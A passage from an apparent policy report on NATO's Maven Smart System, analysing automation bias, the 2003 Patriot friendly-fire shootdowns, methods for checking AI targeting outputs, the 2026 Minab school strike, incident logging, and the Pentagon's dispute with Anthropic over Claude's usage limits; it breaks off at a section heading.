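David told SIGNAL Media that the team would double in size in the coming months. A team of sixteen could do the same reviews with eleven people to spare, but its priority is still connecting systems. If the number of builders grew to 400, the ratio of builders to team members would return to where it started. Engineers and analysts from NCIA and Allied Command Transformation help by developing software on the platform, but that work leaves them little time to check what others build.

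The task force therefore can't inspect everything itself. Builders could review one another's work, leaving the task force to examine only applications that affect targets or the movement of forces. A builder could start with a harmless tool, such as a meeting calendar, and earn permission to publish riskier ones by finding faults that an instructor has hidden in a practice application. David recommends "breaking things and playing with things", which is good advice if builders do it on a test copy. Signs that quality control has failed include applications whose owners have left the headquarters, and two applications that give different strengths for the same battalion.

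### Two aircraft shot down in 2003

The best-documented case of soldiers trusting a military computer too much involves Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system. Its radar tracks objects, its computer classifies them, and its crew can fire missiles at them. Patriot controls a weapon, while MSS NATO gives a headquarters information, and the 2003 version of Patriot followed programmed rules instead of learning from data. But like MSS NATO's users, Patriot crews had to decide quickly whether to believe a label on a screen.

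In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq was beginning its descent to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent the aircraft an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but received no reply. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired a missile that killed both airmen.

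The RAF's board of inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributing causes. One was that the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from around the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

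The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought these codes would have made the accident less likely, although a power failure might have stopped that signal too. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach their headquarters through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture.

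Crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised on generic threats, with little attention to false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The US investigation focused more on the aircraft. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the IFF failure and found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules but considered the rules too weak to protect a friendly aircraft. The British account is more useful for training because it explains how a crew could follow the rules and still kill two allies.

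On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in Iraq, heading back to their carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how one Patriot battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. Each unit's report made the others more confident. The centre ordered two missiles launched, and they killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

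The three sites had treated their agreement as confirmation. An officer in a NATO headquarters could make the same mistake if three applications show the same vehicle, because all three may be reading one faulty record.

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| **Software** | Criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad | Two batteries and a command centre took the aircraft for a missile; the released summary gave no technical reason |
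| **Identification signals** | Faulty IFF on the aircraft; missing codes at the battery | Not explained in the released summary |
| **Shared picture** | Battery had poor links to its headquarters | Linked sites reinforced one another's error |
| **Rules** | The crew followed them, but they were too weak | Central Command took no disciplinary action; one report mentions violated launch procedures |
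| **Training** | Crews learned to trust the system and fire early | A later Army inquiry criticised "rote drills" in Patriot training |

The claim about launch procedures is weakly supported because its source, NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, is an unofficial, reworded copy of a news report.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted IFF signal had "performed very poorly" throughout the war, as it had in many earlier training exercises. The task force also pointed out that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, even a tiny error rate could kill allies. But those nine were all the missiles that threatened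 the areas the batteries were defending, and none did any damage. Crews had good reasons to trust Patriot against ballistic missiles, and training them to distrust it in general could have led them to let one through.

Patriot crews needed to know where the system failed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, writes that operational tests had already revealed Patriot's classification errors, but that this information never reached the crews' training. The Army had also put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley, who led the Army Research Laboratory's work on the shootdowns, traces the crews' mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. He writes that the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide, while the British board puts the time at a minute. The board had the aircraft's data recorder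 and witness statements, so its figure seems more reliable. A trained crew could use a minute to call another unit, but in ten seconds it would have almost no time to question the system's classification.

By December 2004 the U.S. Army (2004) had announced changes to hardware, software and procedures, including satellite radio for better contact with higher headquarters. Training proved harder to improve. In 2005 and 2006, Hawley's team watched soldiers prepare for a test of new Patriot software. The soldiers completed the scheduled training without reaching the required performance, and conditions like those that led to the shootdowns still occurred frequently during the test. NATO should therefore be wary of using the number of people who have finished a Maven course as a measure of readiness.

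Allied air defenders still shoot down friendly aircraft. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian attacks, and all six crew members survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). The cause was still under investigation when CENTCOM reported the incident, so the case is not yet evidence about automation bias.

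### The experiments with cadets and the public

Researchers broadly agree that training should help. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) recommends practical guidance and training so that people assess a system's outputs critically. There is much less evidence on how soldiers respond to AI advice, and most of what follows comes from one experimental design.

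Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to look at each aircraft. In most rounds they gave a first answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was correct, and whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained.

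People who knew least about AI had about a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident.

If the curve holds for NATO's staff, a short course could make some of them worse at judging the software by taking them from little knowledge to a moderate amount. That would be a problem for a headquarters whose programme is mostly online. But the experiment compared different people at one point in time and did not follow anyone through a course. It also counted every switch of answer, including from wrong to right, so the curve measures how much people relied on advice, not how often it misled them.

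For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

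The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%, but those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task. The cadets also made better use of information about the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it had not, while the young civilians switched about equally often in both cases. This suggests that NATO should tell users how well each function did in its tests.

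The study's figures for algorithm aversion, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, are much less useful. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, so a cadet who correctly answered "enemy" and kept that answer after the AI gave the same one seems to count as averse. Advice was correct in roughly half the rounds, so a rate of 45% across all rounds would mean that people rejected about nine in ten pieces of correct advice, which is hard to believe. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in a first answer. The study therefore doesn't show that aversion is more common than automation bias, or that military education leaves aversion unchanged.

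It also does not prove that West Point's training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited took part. They answered three years after the public did, when AI had become far more familiar. They were also better at the task, with 77% correct during practice against 52% for the public, which is little better than chance. The cadets were still better at resisting wrong advice after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. However, participants' AI background did not predict errors in that analysis, which gives some reason to doubt that knowledge of AI is what protects people.

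The experiment also included no errors of omission, in which the operator does nothing because the software raises no alert. Such errors may be common in a headquarters that watches a long border through one screen. Working alone to identify a picture in ten seconds is also quite different from arguing over a target with a dozen colleagues from different countries.

Kahn and colleagues also describe a case of the opposite error. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. A course built only on the Patriot cases would not prepare officers for this error.

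### Measuring both kinds of error

NATO could test its staff with exercise cases to which instructors know the answers. Suppose an operator must accept or reject each of 200 recommendations from the software, 40 of which are wrong. If the operator accepts 18 of the 40 wrong recommendations, the over-reliance rate is 18/40, or 45%. If the operator also rejects 16 of the 160 right ones, the under-reliance rate is 16/160, or 10%.

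The operator has made the right decision in 22 + 144 = 166 cases, or 83%. That looks respectable, and slightly better than the software's 80%. But a second operator could reach the same score with the opposite fault:

| | Wrong outputs followed (of 40) | Correct outputs rejected (of 160) | Right decisions (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First operator** | 18 (45%) | 16 (10%) | 166 (83%) |
| **Second operator** | 2 (5%) | 32 (20%) | 166 (83%) |
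| **Someone who accepts everything** | 40 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 160 (80%) |

If the wrong outputs are civilian trucks that the software has labelled as rocket launchers, the first operator approves 18 of them as targets and the second approves only two, but the second also rejects 32 real launchers. A headquarters that recorded only the 83% figure would send both operators to the same refresher course, although the first needs practice at finding contrary evidence and the second needs to see how often the software was right.

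With more accurate software, the first operator could lower overall accuracy. If the software is wrong in only 20 of 200 cases and the operator's rates stay the same, the operator catches 11 errors but rejects 18 correct outputs. The final accuracy is 86.5%, compared with 90% if the operator had accepted every output. At these rates, the operator improves on the software's accuracy only if the software is wrong more than about 15% of the time. Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily justify removing the operator, because approving a strike on a civilian truck may be far worse than missing a launcher. NATO commanders should therefore decide how to weigh the two errors before they look at anyone's score.

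In some training exercises, instructors should ask for the operator's own answer before revealing the software's. Otherwise they can't distinguish an operator whom the software misled from one who would have made the same mistake alone. They should also include exercises in which the software fails to flag a real threat.

Forty errors is a small sample. An operator who followed 18 of them could easily have a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 60%, so the result can justify coaching but not ranking officers. Errors are also more frequent in this exercise than they should be in daily use. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. An officer who is alert in an exercise may therefore be much less alert after three months with few errors. Instructors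 could check by inserting a few known errors into routine training later.

### Training staff from 32 nations

Officers usually spend two or three years at a NATO headquarters. If MSS NATO has 10,000 users who stay for three years on average, more than 60 newcomers need training every week. An annual course would leave some of them untrained for most of a year. Departures also affect applications, because the officer who knows why a filter excludes certain vehicles may have left by the time it goes wrong. Builders should therefore hand over each application to a named successor, who runs its tests before the builder leaves. Task Force Maven will soon have a handover too, as David plans to retire in early 2027.

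Newcomers arrive with different experience. An officer from Poland may have used Maven at home, while one from Germany may have used something else. A single course would be too basic for some and too advanced for others, so each newcomer could start with 20 practice cases and then take only the lessons they need. Experience with another version does not guarantee good judgement. A user of US Maven might assume that a symbol or a confidence score means the same in MSS NATO when the models and thresholds behind it differ.

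NATO's staff work mostly in English, which many of them learned as a second or third language. A reader in a hurry may miss the difference between "may" and "is likely to", and a language model's fluent English can make a weak claim sound authoritative. Instructors could measure whether this increases automation bias by giving officers half of the exercise cases in English and half in their first language, then comparing the over-reliance rates. Until they have results, nobody should assume that it does, but the platform can already show a number or a fixed scale next to each probability term.

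Rank makes disagreement harder. Once a general has called the picture convincing, a lieutenant is unlikely to point out that the image is two days old. Staff could write down their judgements separately before the discussion, and the most junior could speak first. Generals should do the exercise cases too. They may resist a test that could embarrass them, so instructors could give them their scores in private.

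Palantir's staff know the software best, and having them teach its functions is cheap and sensible. But a supplier has little reason to dwell on its product's failures, and may not know which failures matter most in a headquarters. NATO's own instructors should write the lessons on errors, using faults that testers and users have reported. New faults should reach the course within days, which did not happen with Patriot. Every course should include examples of MSS NATO being wrong.

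Training also has to preserve the skills that the software replaces. A US Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". Exercises with the platform switched off can maintain these skills, but officers also need them while it is running. An officer who regularly works out by hand how far a tank column can travel in a night will notice if the screen shows one covering 300 kilometres in two hours.

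## Checking outputs during operations

Testing can establish how often MSS NATO is wrong, and training can teach staff what its mistakes look like, but during an operation somebody still has to decide whether to believe a given output. Dorsey (2025) writes in *Proportionality under Pressure* that people often regard errors in decision-support systems as non-critical because they presume that human oversight will correct them. Oversight can be relied on to do this only if the person checking the output has a method for finding errors and the time to use it.

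NATO does not appear to have published such a method for MSS NATO. A workable one has five steps:

1. Open the provenance.
2. Test the age of the data.
3. Find a source that does not share the same origin.
4. Look for contrary evidence.
5. Record the reason for accepting or rejecting the output.

The first two steps take a minute or two and can rule out an output before anyone sends a drone to look at it.

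### The five steps at a bus depot

At 10:00, MSS NATO labels the hypothetical bus depot a "probable brigade headquarters, 84%". The officer opens the provenance and finds a satellite image from 08:00 and radio signals from 09:20. A detector labelled the trucks in the image, and an analyst confirmed them. A model then combined the trucks with the signals and inferred a headquarters. No person has confirmed that inference, so it needs the closest check. If the provenance doesn't open, or a nation has hidden its source, the officer can ask that nation's liaison officer how old the report is and what kind of sensor produced it. Without an answer, the officer can treat the output as a lead to follow up, but not as a basis for an attack.

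Every record has at least three ages: the time since the sensor collected the data, the time since somebody last judged what the object is, and the time since anyone last edited the record. The time since the last edit is the easiest to display but the least useful, because a ten-year-old judgement about a building can appear new after a clerk corrects the spelling of the town.

As a rough estimate, if headquarters of this kind stay in one place for 12 hours on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment, the chance that one is still there after t hours is e^(−t/12). That chance is 85% after two hours, so confidence should fall from the original 84% to about 71% by 10:00 and about 51% by 14:00. Real headquarters don't move at random, but the platform could still use such a formula to set a maximum age for information about each type of target. Information about buildings needs an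 expiry date too, because their use can change.

The radio signals are not a fully independent second source if the software used the image to decide which signals came from the depot. Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026), in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper from the London think tank RUSI, point out that direction-finding becomes less accurate at long range and that an enemy can transmit false signals. They write that staff will need sensors in the air or in space to confirm the target, unless it is somewhere remote and unpopulated. Other teams will also want those sensors. The analyst who reads the new image should not see the 84% first, since knowing it would influence what they expect to find.

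In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross comments on a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. The committee considers that relying on a single system's output to judge whether an object is a military target is unlikely to meet the legal duty to assess all available information. It recommends designing systems so that users can check an output against another source.

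The officer looks for contrary evidence by asking what would be visible if the platform were wrong. If the site is a working bus depot, buses will leave every morning and passengers will queue outside. An officer who searches only for antennas and guards will usually find something that resembles them. Public maps, local news and the bus company's website are also worth checking, but searching for the depot by name on a public search engine could warn the enemy. A headquarters could reduce this risk by keeping a copy of public maps and listings on its own network and updating it every night.

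The recorded reason should be specific enough for an investigator to test, such as "Accepted: drone at 10:09 shows antennas and guards, no buses" rather than "reviewed and confirmed." Officers should also record why they reject a proposal, because the platform may propose the same depot again an hour later to a different officer.

The whole check might take ten minutes if a drone is already nearby. The recommended aircraft needs 20 minutes to arrive, so staff can do the check during the flight and turn the aircraft back if the answer is no. A check delays an attack only when it takes longer than the other preparations.

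### Which outputs need all five steps

A headquarters can't check every output thoroughly. How much checking an output needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether someone else will review the output later.

| Output | Check | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposed target, collateral damage estimate, or removal of a site from the protected list** | All five steps, by someone who did not prepare the output | Nobody can reverse a strike |
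| **Warning of an attack, or advice to move a brigade** | Provenance and age at once, and the rest while troops get ready | Waiting can cost lives, and commanders can cancel a move |
| **Supply route or spare-parts forecast** | Provenance and age, with all five steps for one in 20 | Mistakes waste time and money, but somebody usually notices |
| **Meeting summary, background translation or exercise script** | The user compares important passages with the original | A mistake does little harm |

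An output that has had only a light check should be checked more thoroughly before it is used for a higher-stakes purpose. A translated newspaper article, for example, needs little scrutiny until an analyst cites it in a target folder. The platform could label each output with the check it has had, and block it from targeting applications if that check was lighter than targeting requires.

To find missing alerts, staff could pick a few quiet areas at random every day and look at the raw images.

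### Ten minutes each for 3,000 targets

Tollast and colleagues quote an unnamed European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. If each target takes ten minutes to check, the headquarters needs 500 hours of review a day, or 63 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. If it has only 20 reviewers working those shifts, they have 3.2 minutes per target.

The headquarters needs more than 63 reviewers, because that figure leaves out breaks and time spent waiting for images. If these take up a quarter of each shift, it needs 84. If each reviewer also works only five days a week, it needs about 117 to cover all seven days.

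The general can therefore accept fewer targets, add staff or weaken the checks. To compare these options, assume that 5% of the proposed targets are wrong, that a ten-minute check catches 80% of the errors and that a 3.2-minute check catches 40%. These percentages are invented because nobody has published real ones.

| Choice | Reviewers | Minutes per target | Targets checked per day | Wrong targets that get through |
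|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More staff** | 63 | 10 | 3,000 | 30 |
| **Weaker checks** | 20 | 3.2 | 3,000 | 90 |
| **Fewer targets** | 20 | 10 | 960 | About 10 |

Adding reviewers is hard even for a rich alliance, because they need clearances, training and access to several nations' data. It would also undercut one reason for buying the software, which was to need fewer people. Letting checks weaken is easiest because it requires no decision. When the number of proposals rises and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers have less time for each target.

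Reviewing fewer targets is usually the best choice, because a force can rarely attack 3,000 in a day. If it has the aircraft and munitions for 500, staff can leave the other 2,500 as unconfirmed leads and have all 20 reviewers work on the 500, which allows about 19 minutes per target. This gives the software's ranking more influence, because it determines which targets are reviewed properly, so reviewers should also check a random sample from further down the list.

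Some officers would object that this is too slow. Practitioners told Tollast and colleagues that NATO's enemies don't feel bound by such rules, and that slowing down for legal and ethical safeguards creates an unacceptable risk on the battlefield. That objection is reasonable when the target is a rocket launcher about to fire, but much weaker when it is a building that has stood in the same place for 20 years. The ICRC notes that armies have recognised "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

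Slides from the team behind Britain's Digital Targeting Web, a national programme separate from MSS NATO, list the principle that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues reply that safeguards inherently slow a process down. They are right about a single target, but over a whole campaign a check can save time by preventing a wasted missile and a second attack. It would be unwise to promise commanders that it always will.

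A headquarters can tell from its own records whether checks have become a formality. Warning signs include decisions made before the image could have loaded and acceptance rates that rise towards the end of a shift. A second team could also repeat the full check on 5% of the accepted targets. For 3,000 targets a day, this would take 25 hours of work a day, or just over three reviewers.

### When two nations agree for the same reason

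Commanders are more confident that a target has been correctly identified when a second ally agrees, but the strength of that evidence depends on where the two nations got their information.

Suppose nations A and B each misjudge 5% of targets. If their errors are independent, both misjudge the same target in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases, or seven or eight out of 3,000 targets.

Now suppose both read the same platform, and a shared source, such as an outdated database, causes three of those five percentage points. Every error the database causes in A also occurs in B, so both are wrong in at least 3% of cases, and their separate errors coincide in another 0.04%. Both are therefore wrong on about 91 of the 3,000 targets, 12 times as many as before. B's agreement has reduced the risk from 5% to 3%, although the commander may believe it is now close to zero. Consulting all 32 allies wouldn't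 reduce the risk below 3% if they all used that database.

Allies that keep their own systems can therefore provide a check on MSS NATO. A French analyst who reaches the same conclusion from French images on French software provides much better confirmation than a French officer at Brunssum who opens the same screen as everyone else. But Tollast and colleagues warn that one ally's system may flag a danger to civilians at a site while another ally's unconnected system wrongly shows it as a legitimate target. Two allies using separate systems might also spend scarce missiles on the same target.

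Each nation should assess the target before it sees the other's conclusion, and the two should then exchange results. If they disagree, the attack should stop until staff find out which source explains the disagreement. The platform can give every original report an identifier and warn users when two assessments rely on the same report. Such a warning would reveal the existence of a restricted report, so in those cases a release officer with access to both assessments could answer only "independent" or "not independent".

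### US Maven in the war with Iran

The most important public evidence about how this kind of platform performs under pressure comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. This evidence concerns US Maven, not MSS NATO. US forces struck over 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, and O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the figure at 13,000 after a month.

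According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that US Maven identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed how to attack. Accounts differ on the role of the language model Claude. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reports that it did not directly create targets but helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

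Checking 1,000 targets at ten minutes each takes 167 hours, a day's work for 21 reviewers. The average over the month, about 430 targets a day, would need only nine or ten. Reviewers must also look at proposals they reject, so the real workload was larger, but a military the size of America's could have managed it. The pace alone therefore does not show that proper checks were impossible. Tollast and colleagues write that strikes on this scale were possible only because the military had collated decades of data. This suggests that staff had probably prepared many of the targets long before the war, which left plenty of time to check them, though the information could also have become outdated.

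At around 10:45 on the first morning, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cite reports that at least 175 people were killed, about 120 of them children, while Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults. According to the legal website Just Security, the school is on the same block as buildings that the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards used, and those buildings were a lawful target. The school had once been inside the naval compound. Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media.

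Press reports give two main causes, and critics suggest a third. The best supported is old intelligence. Sources told CNN that the military hit the school by accident, at least partly because of outdated information that the site was a naval base, the US broadcaster KEYT reports. The second is a missed warning. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people who needed it because their systems were not connected.

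The third suggested cause, over-reliance on AI, is much less certain. The Arms Control Association reports that critics blame it for targeting errors and civilian deaths across the war. But O'Connor cites former officials who think that the AI-supported systems largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. In March, officials told The New York Times that the mistake was probably human error and unlikely to have come from new technology. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agree. Both reports rely on unnamed people, some of whom may have been protecting a programme or themselves. Palantir leaves responsibility with its military customers.

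No public source establishes that US Maven or Claude selected the school, or that an officer approved the strike because software recommended it. The public evidence also does not rule out that software contributed to the mistake. A platform that accurately displays an outdated record is working as programmed, but it can still make the record look more reliable than it is. However, staff using paper folders could have made the same mistake from the same record.

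The reported facts show that three checks had the best chance of preventing the strike. The first was checking the age of the building's classification, which would have been a warning even if the latest image was new. The second was comparing new satellite images with old ones. Semafor reports that the images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target without that comparison. The third was searching public sources, which should have turned up the school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions.

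Wyoming Public Media's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dramatically scaled back an office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. Nobody has shown that a full-sized office would have caught the error, but the cut weakened the US military's checks just before the number of targets rose.

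A preliminary US assessment in March found the United States at fault for the Iran school strike, and the Pentagon opened a formal investigation. Investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the later delay arose because the case needed further examination, as the failures went back years and involved several layers. In early July, Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been struck. Lawmakers were still demanding the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In September, the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility (The Yeshiva World, 2026).

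The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence. This use of AI is sensible because software can compare old and new images of thousands of sites and flag any new walls. However, the verifying software must not identify buildings from the same database as the targeting software, or it will repeat any errors in that database.

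### What to record

Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, quotes a US military spokesperson who said in March 2026 that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes. The investigation concerns a different strike from the one in Minab. If the spokesperson was right, the military cannot compare the error rates of strikes with and without AI, and neither critics nor defenders of US Maven can prove their case from military records.

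Besides the provenance, the software's version, its settings and the commander's screen, the log of MSS NATO should contain:

- which steps a person took and which the software took
- which sources the reviewer opened, and for how long
- every warning or note attached to the object, and whether the reviewer received it
- the reason for accepting or rejecting the output
- what staff later found at the site.

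The last entry is easy to forget because it comes days after the decision, but it is the only one that lets a headquarters calculate how often the outputs it accepted were right in a real operation.

The log needs protection from people who may want to change or delete entries. Digital fingerprints like those that protect labels can help, if each one also covers the fingerprint of the entry before it. Changing or deleting an old entry then breaks the match for every later one. An administrator could still rewrite the whole chain, so every hour a second nation should save a copy of the latest fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the log's contents.

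Heavy logging can make officers less candid in writing. If they expect a prosecutor to read every line, they may write defensively and discuss their real doubts by phone. NATO could reduce this risk by promising not to use review records for ordinary discipline, with an exception for suspected crimes and deliberate falsification.

### Reviewing an incident across nations

In the bus depot case, nation A supplied the image, nation B the aircraft and nation C the commander. Each should have automatic access to the entries about its own data, forces and officers. That isn't enough to explain a wrongful strike, because the mistake may become clear only when the entries are read together. Before an operation, the three nations should therefore agree on a small review team, with one cleared member from each nation and one from a nation that isn't involved. If A won't release an image even to the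 team, its member can at least state in writing when the satellite took it and whether it showed an empty yard.

The team should save the log and a copy of the software on the first day, before an update changes either. It can then run the same data through the same version to see whether the error recurs. If it does, other headquarters are at risk. If it doesn't, the cause may be a person, a late report or a brief connection failure. The team should investigate near misses the same way, because they are more common than disasters and people discuss them more freely.

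A full investigation can take months, but a warning has to go out much sooner. US forces struck roughly 12,000 more targets in the month that began with the Minab strike. It is not public whether anyone told the officers planning those attacks to recheck old building classifications.

NATO could separate warnings about software flaws from the investigations into them. Within a day of finding a flaw, an ally would send a short notice with the software version, the conditions that trigger the error and a temporary precaution. A notice might read, "Detector 4.2 labels snow-covered buses as rocket launchers in low sun. Require a second sensor." It needn't say where the error happened, who made it or which nation's image was involved. It should still be classified, because Russia could use the information to deceive the detector.

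The notice should go to every NATO headquarters that uses the function, to nations such as Poland that are buying their own version, and to any nation whose forces act on the outputs. Palantir or another supplier needs the technical description but not the target folder. Each headquarters or nation then searches its log for outputs from the same version and rechecks any that are still on a target list. An unanswered notice is a sign of trouble, so someone at SHAPE should keep a list of which of them have confirmed the search.

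National pride will discourage disclosure. An ally may not want to admit that its officers nearly bombed a bus station, especially during an election. A fixed deadline helps because it makes sending the notice routine, and somebody has to explain any decision not to send it.

### What parliaments can see

The US Congress has tried to find out what happened in Minab, and it is better placed to do so than an allied parliament would be because its own government controls the platform, the intelligence, the missile and the investigation. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including the Maven Smart System, had identified the school as a target, Air Force Times reports. Central Command declined to comment on AI's role while the investigation continued, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In July, the senators demanded the full, unredacted findings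 and a plan to prevent a repeat. They wrote that the strike, if the reports were true, would be the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

If nation B's aircraft struck a target that an officer from nation C had approved from nation A's image, B's parliament would have to ask about the strike. B's defence minister could truthfully answer that the relevant records belong to NATO or to another ally. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly, where members of national parliaments meet, can debate the matter but has no power to demand the log.

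Nations can improve on this without waiting for NATO. B can keep its own record of each request to use its forces, the evidence its representative saw, and B's reasons for agreeing or refusing. Because the record belongs to B, a cleared parliamentary committee could read it in private, with other nations' intelligence removed. Parliament could make such a record a condition of sending the aircraft.

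NATO could also give all 32 parliaments the same yearly figures: how many outputs staff checked, how many they rejected, how long the median check took, how many accepted targets later proved wrong, and how many flaw notices went out. Some of these figures might have to stay classified during a war. A low rejection rate on its own could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking its outputs. The rate of errors found by the second team would help parliaments tell which.

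## Replacing an AI model and working without the platform

In 2026 the Pentagon had to remove a language model from US Maven while US forces were fighting a war. This is the only large public case of a military replacing a model that its staff had built their work around. It concerns the US platform, so it shows what kinds of work NATO would face, but not how long replacing a model in MSS NATO would take.

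The model was Claude, made by the US company Anthropic. It reached the Pentagon's classified networks in late 2024, and until early 2026 it was the only large language model publicly known to run there, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* It worked like a chatbot on top of existing software, turning large numbers of reports into readable text, and was not connected to any weapon.

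### The dispute over two uses

Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon under a version of its usage policy that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

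In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not want any vendor to have a veto over the military.

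The Pentagon's concern is understandable because a commander can't rely on a tool whose maker may object to the plan. Officials also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic was also well placed to know how its model fails, and the Pentagon had worked under the two limits for more than a year without treating them as a security risk.

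On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats seem inconsistent, because a company is unlikely to be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

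Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic and gave the company six months to hand over its services to another provider. The war with Iran began a day later, and US forces were using Anthropic's products in it.

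### The removal from US Maven

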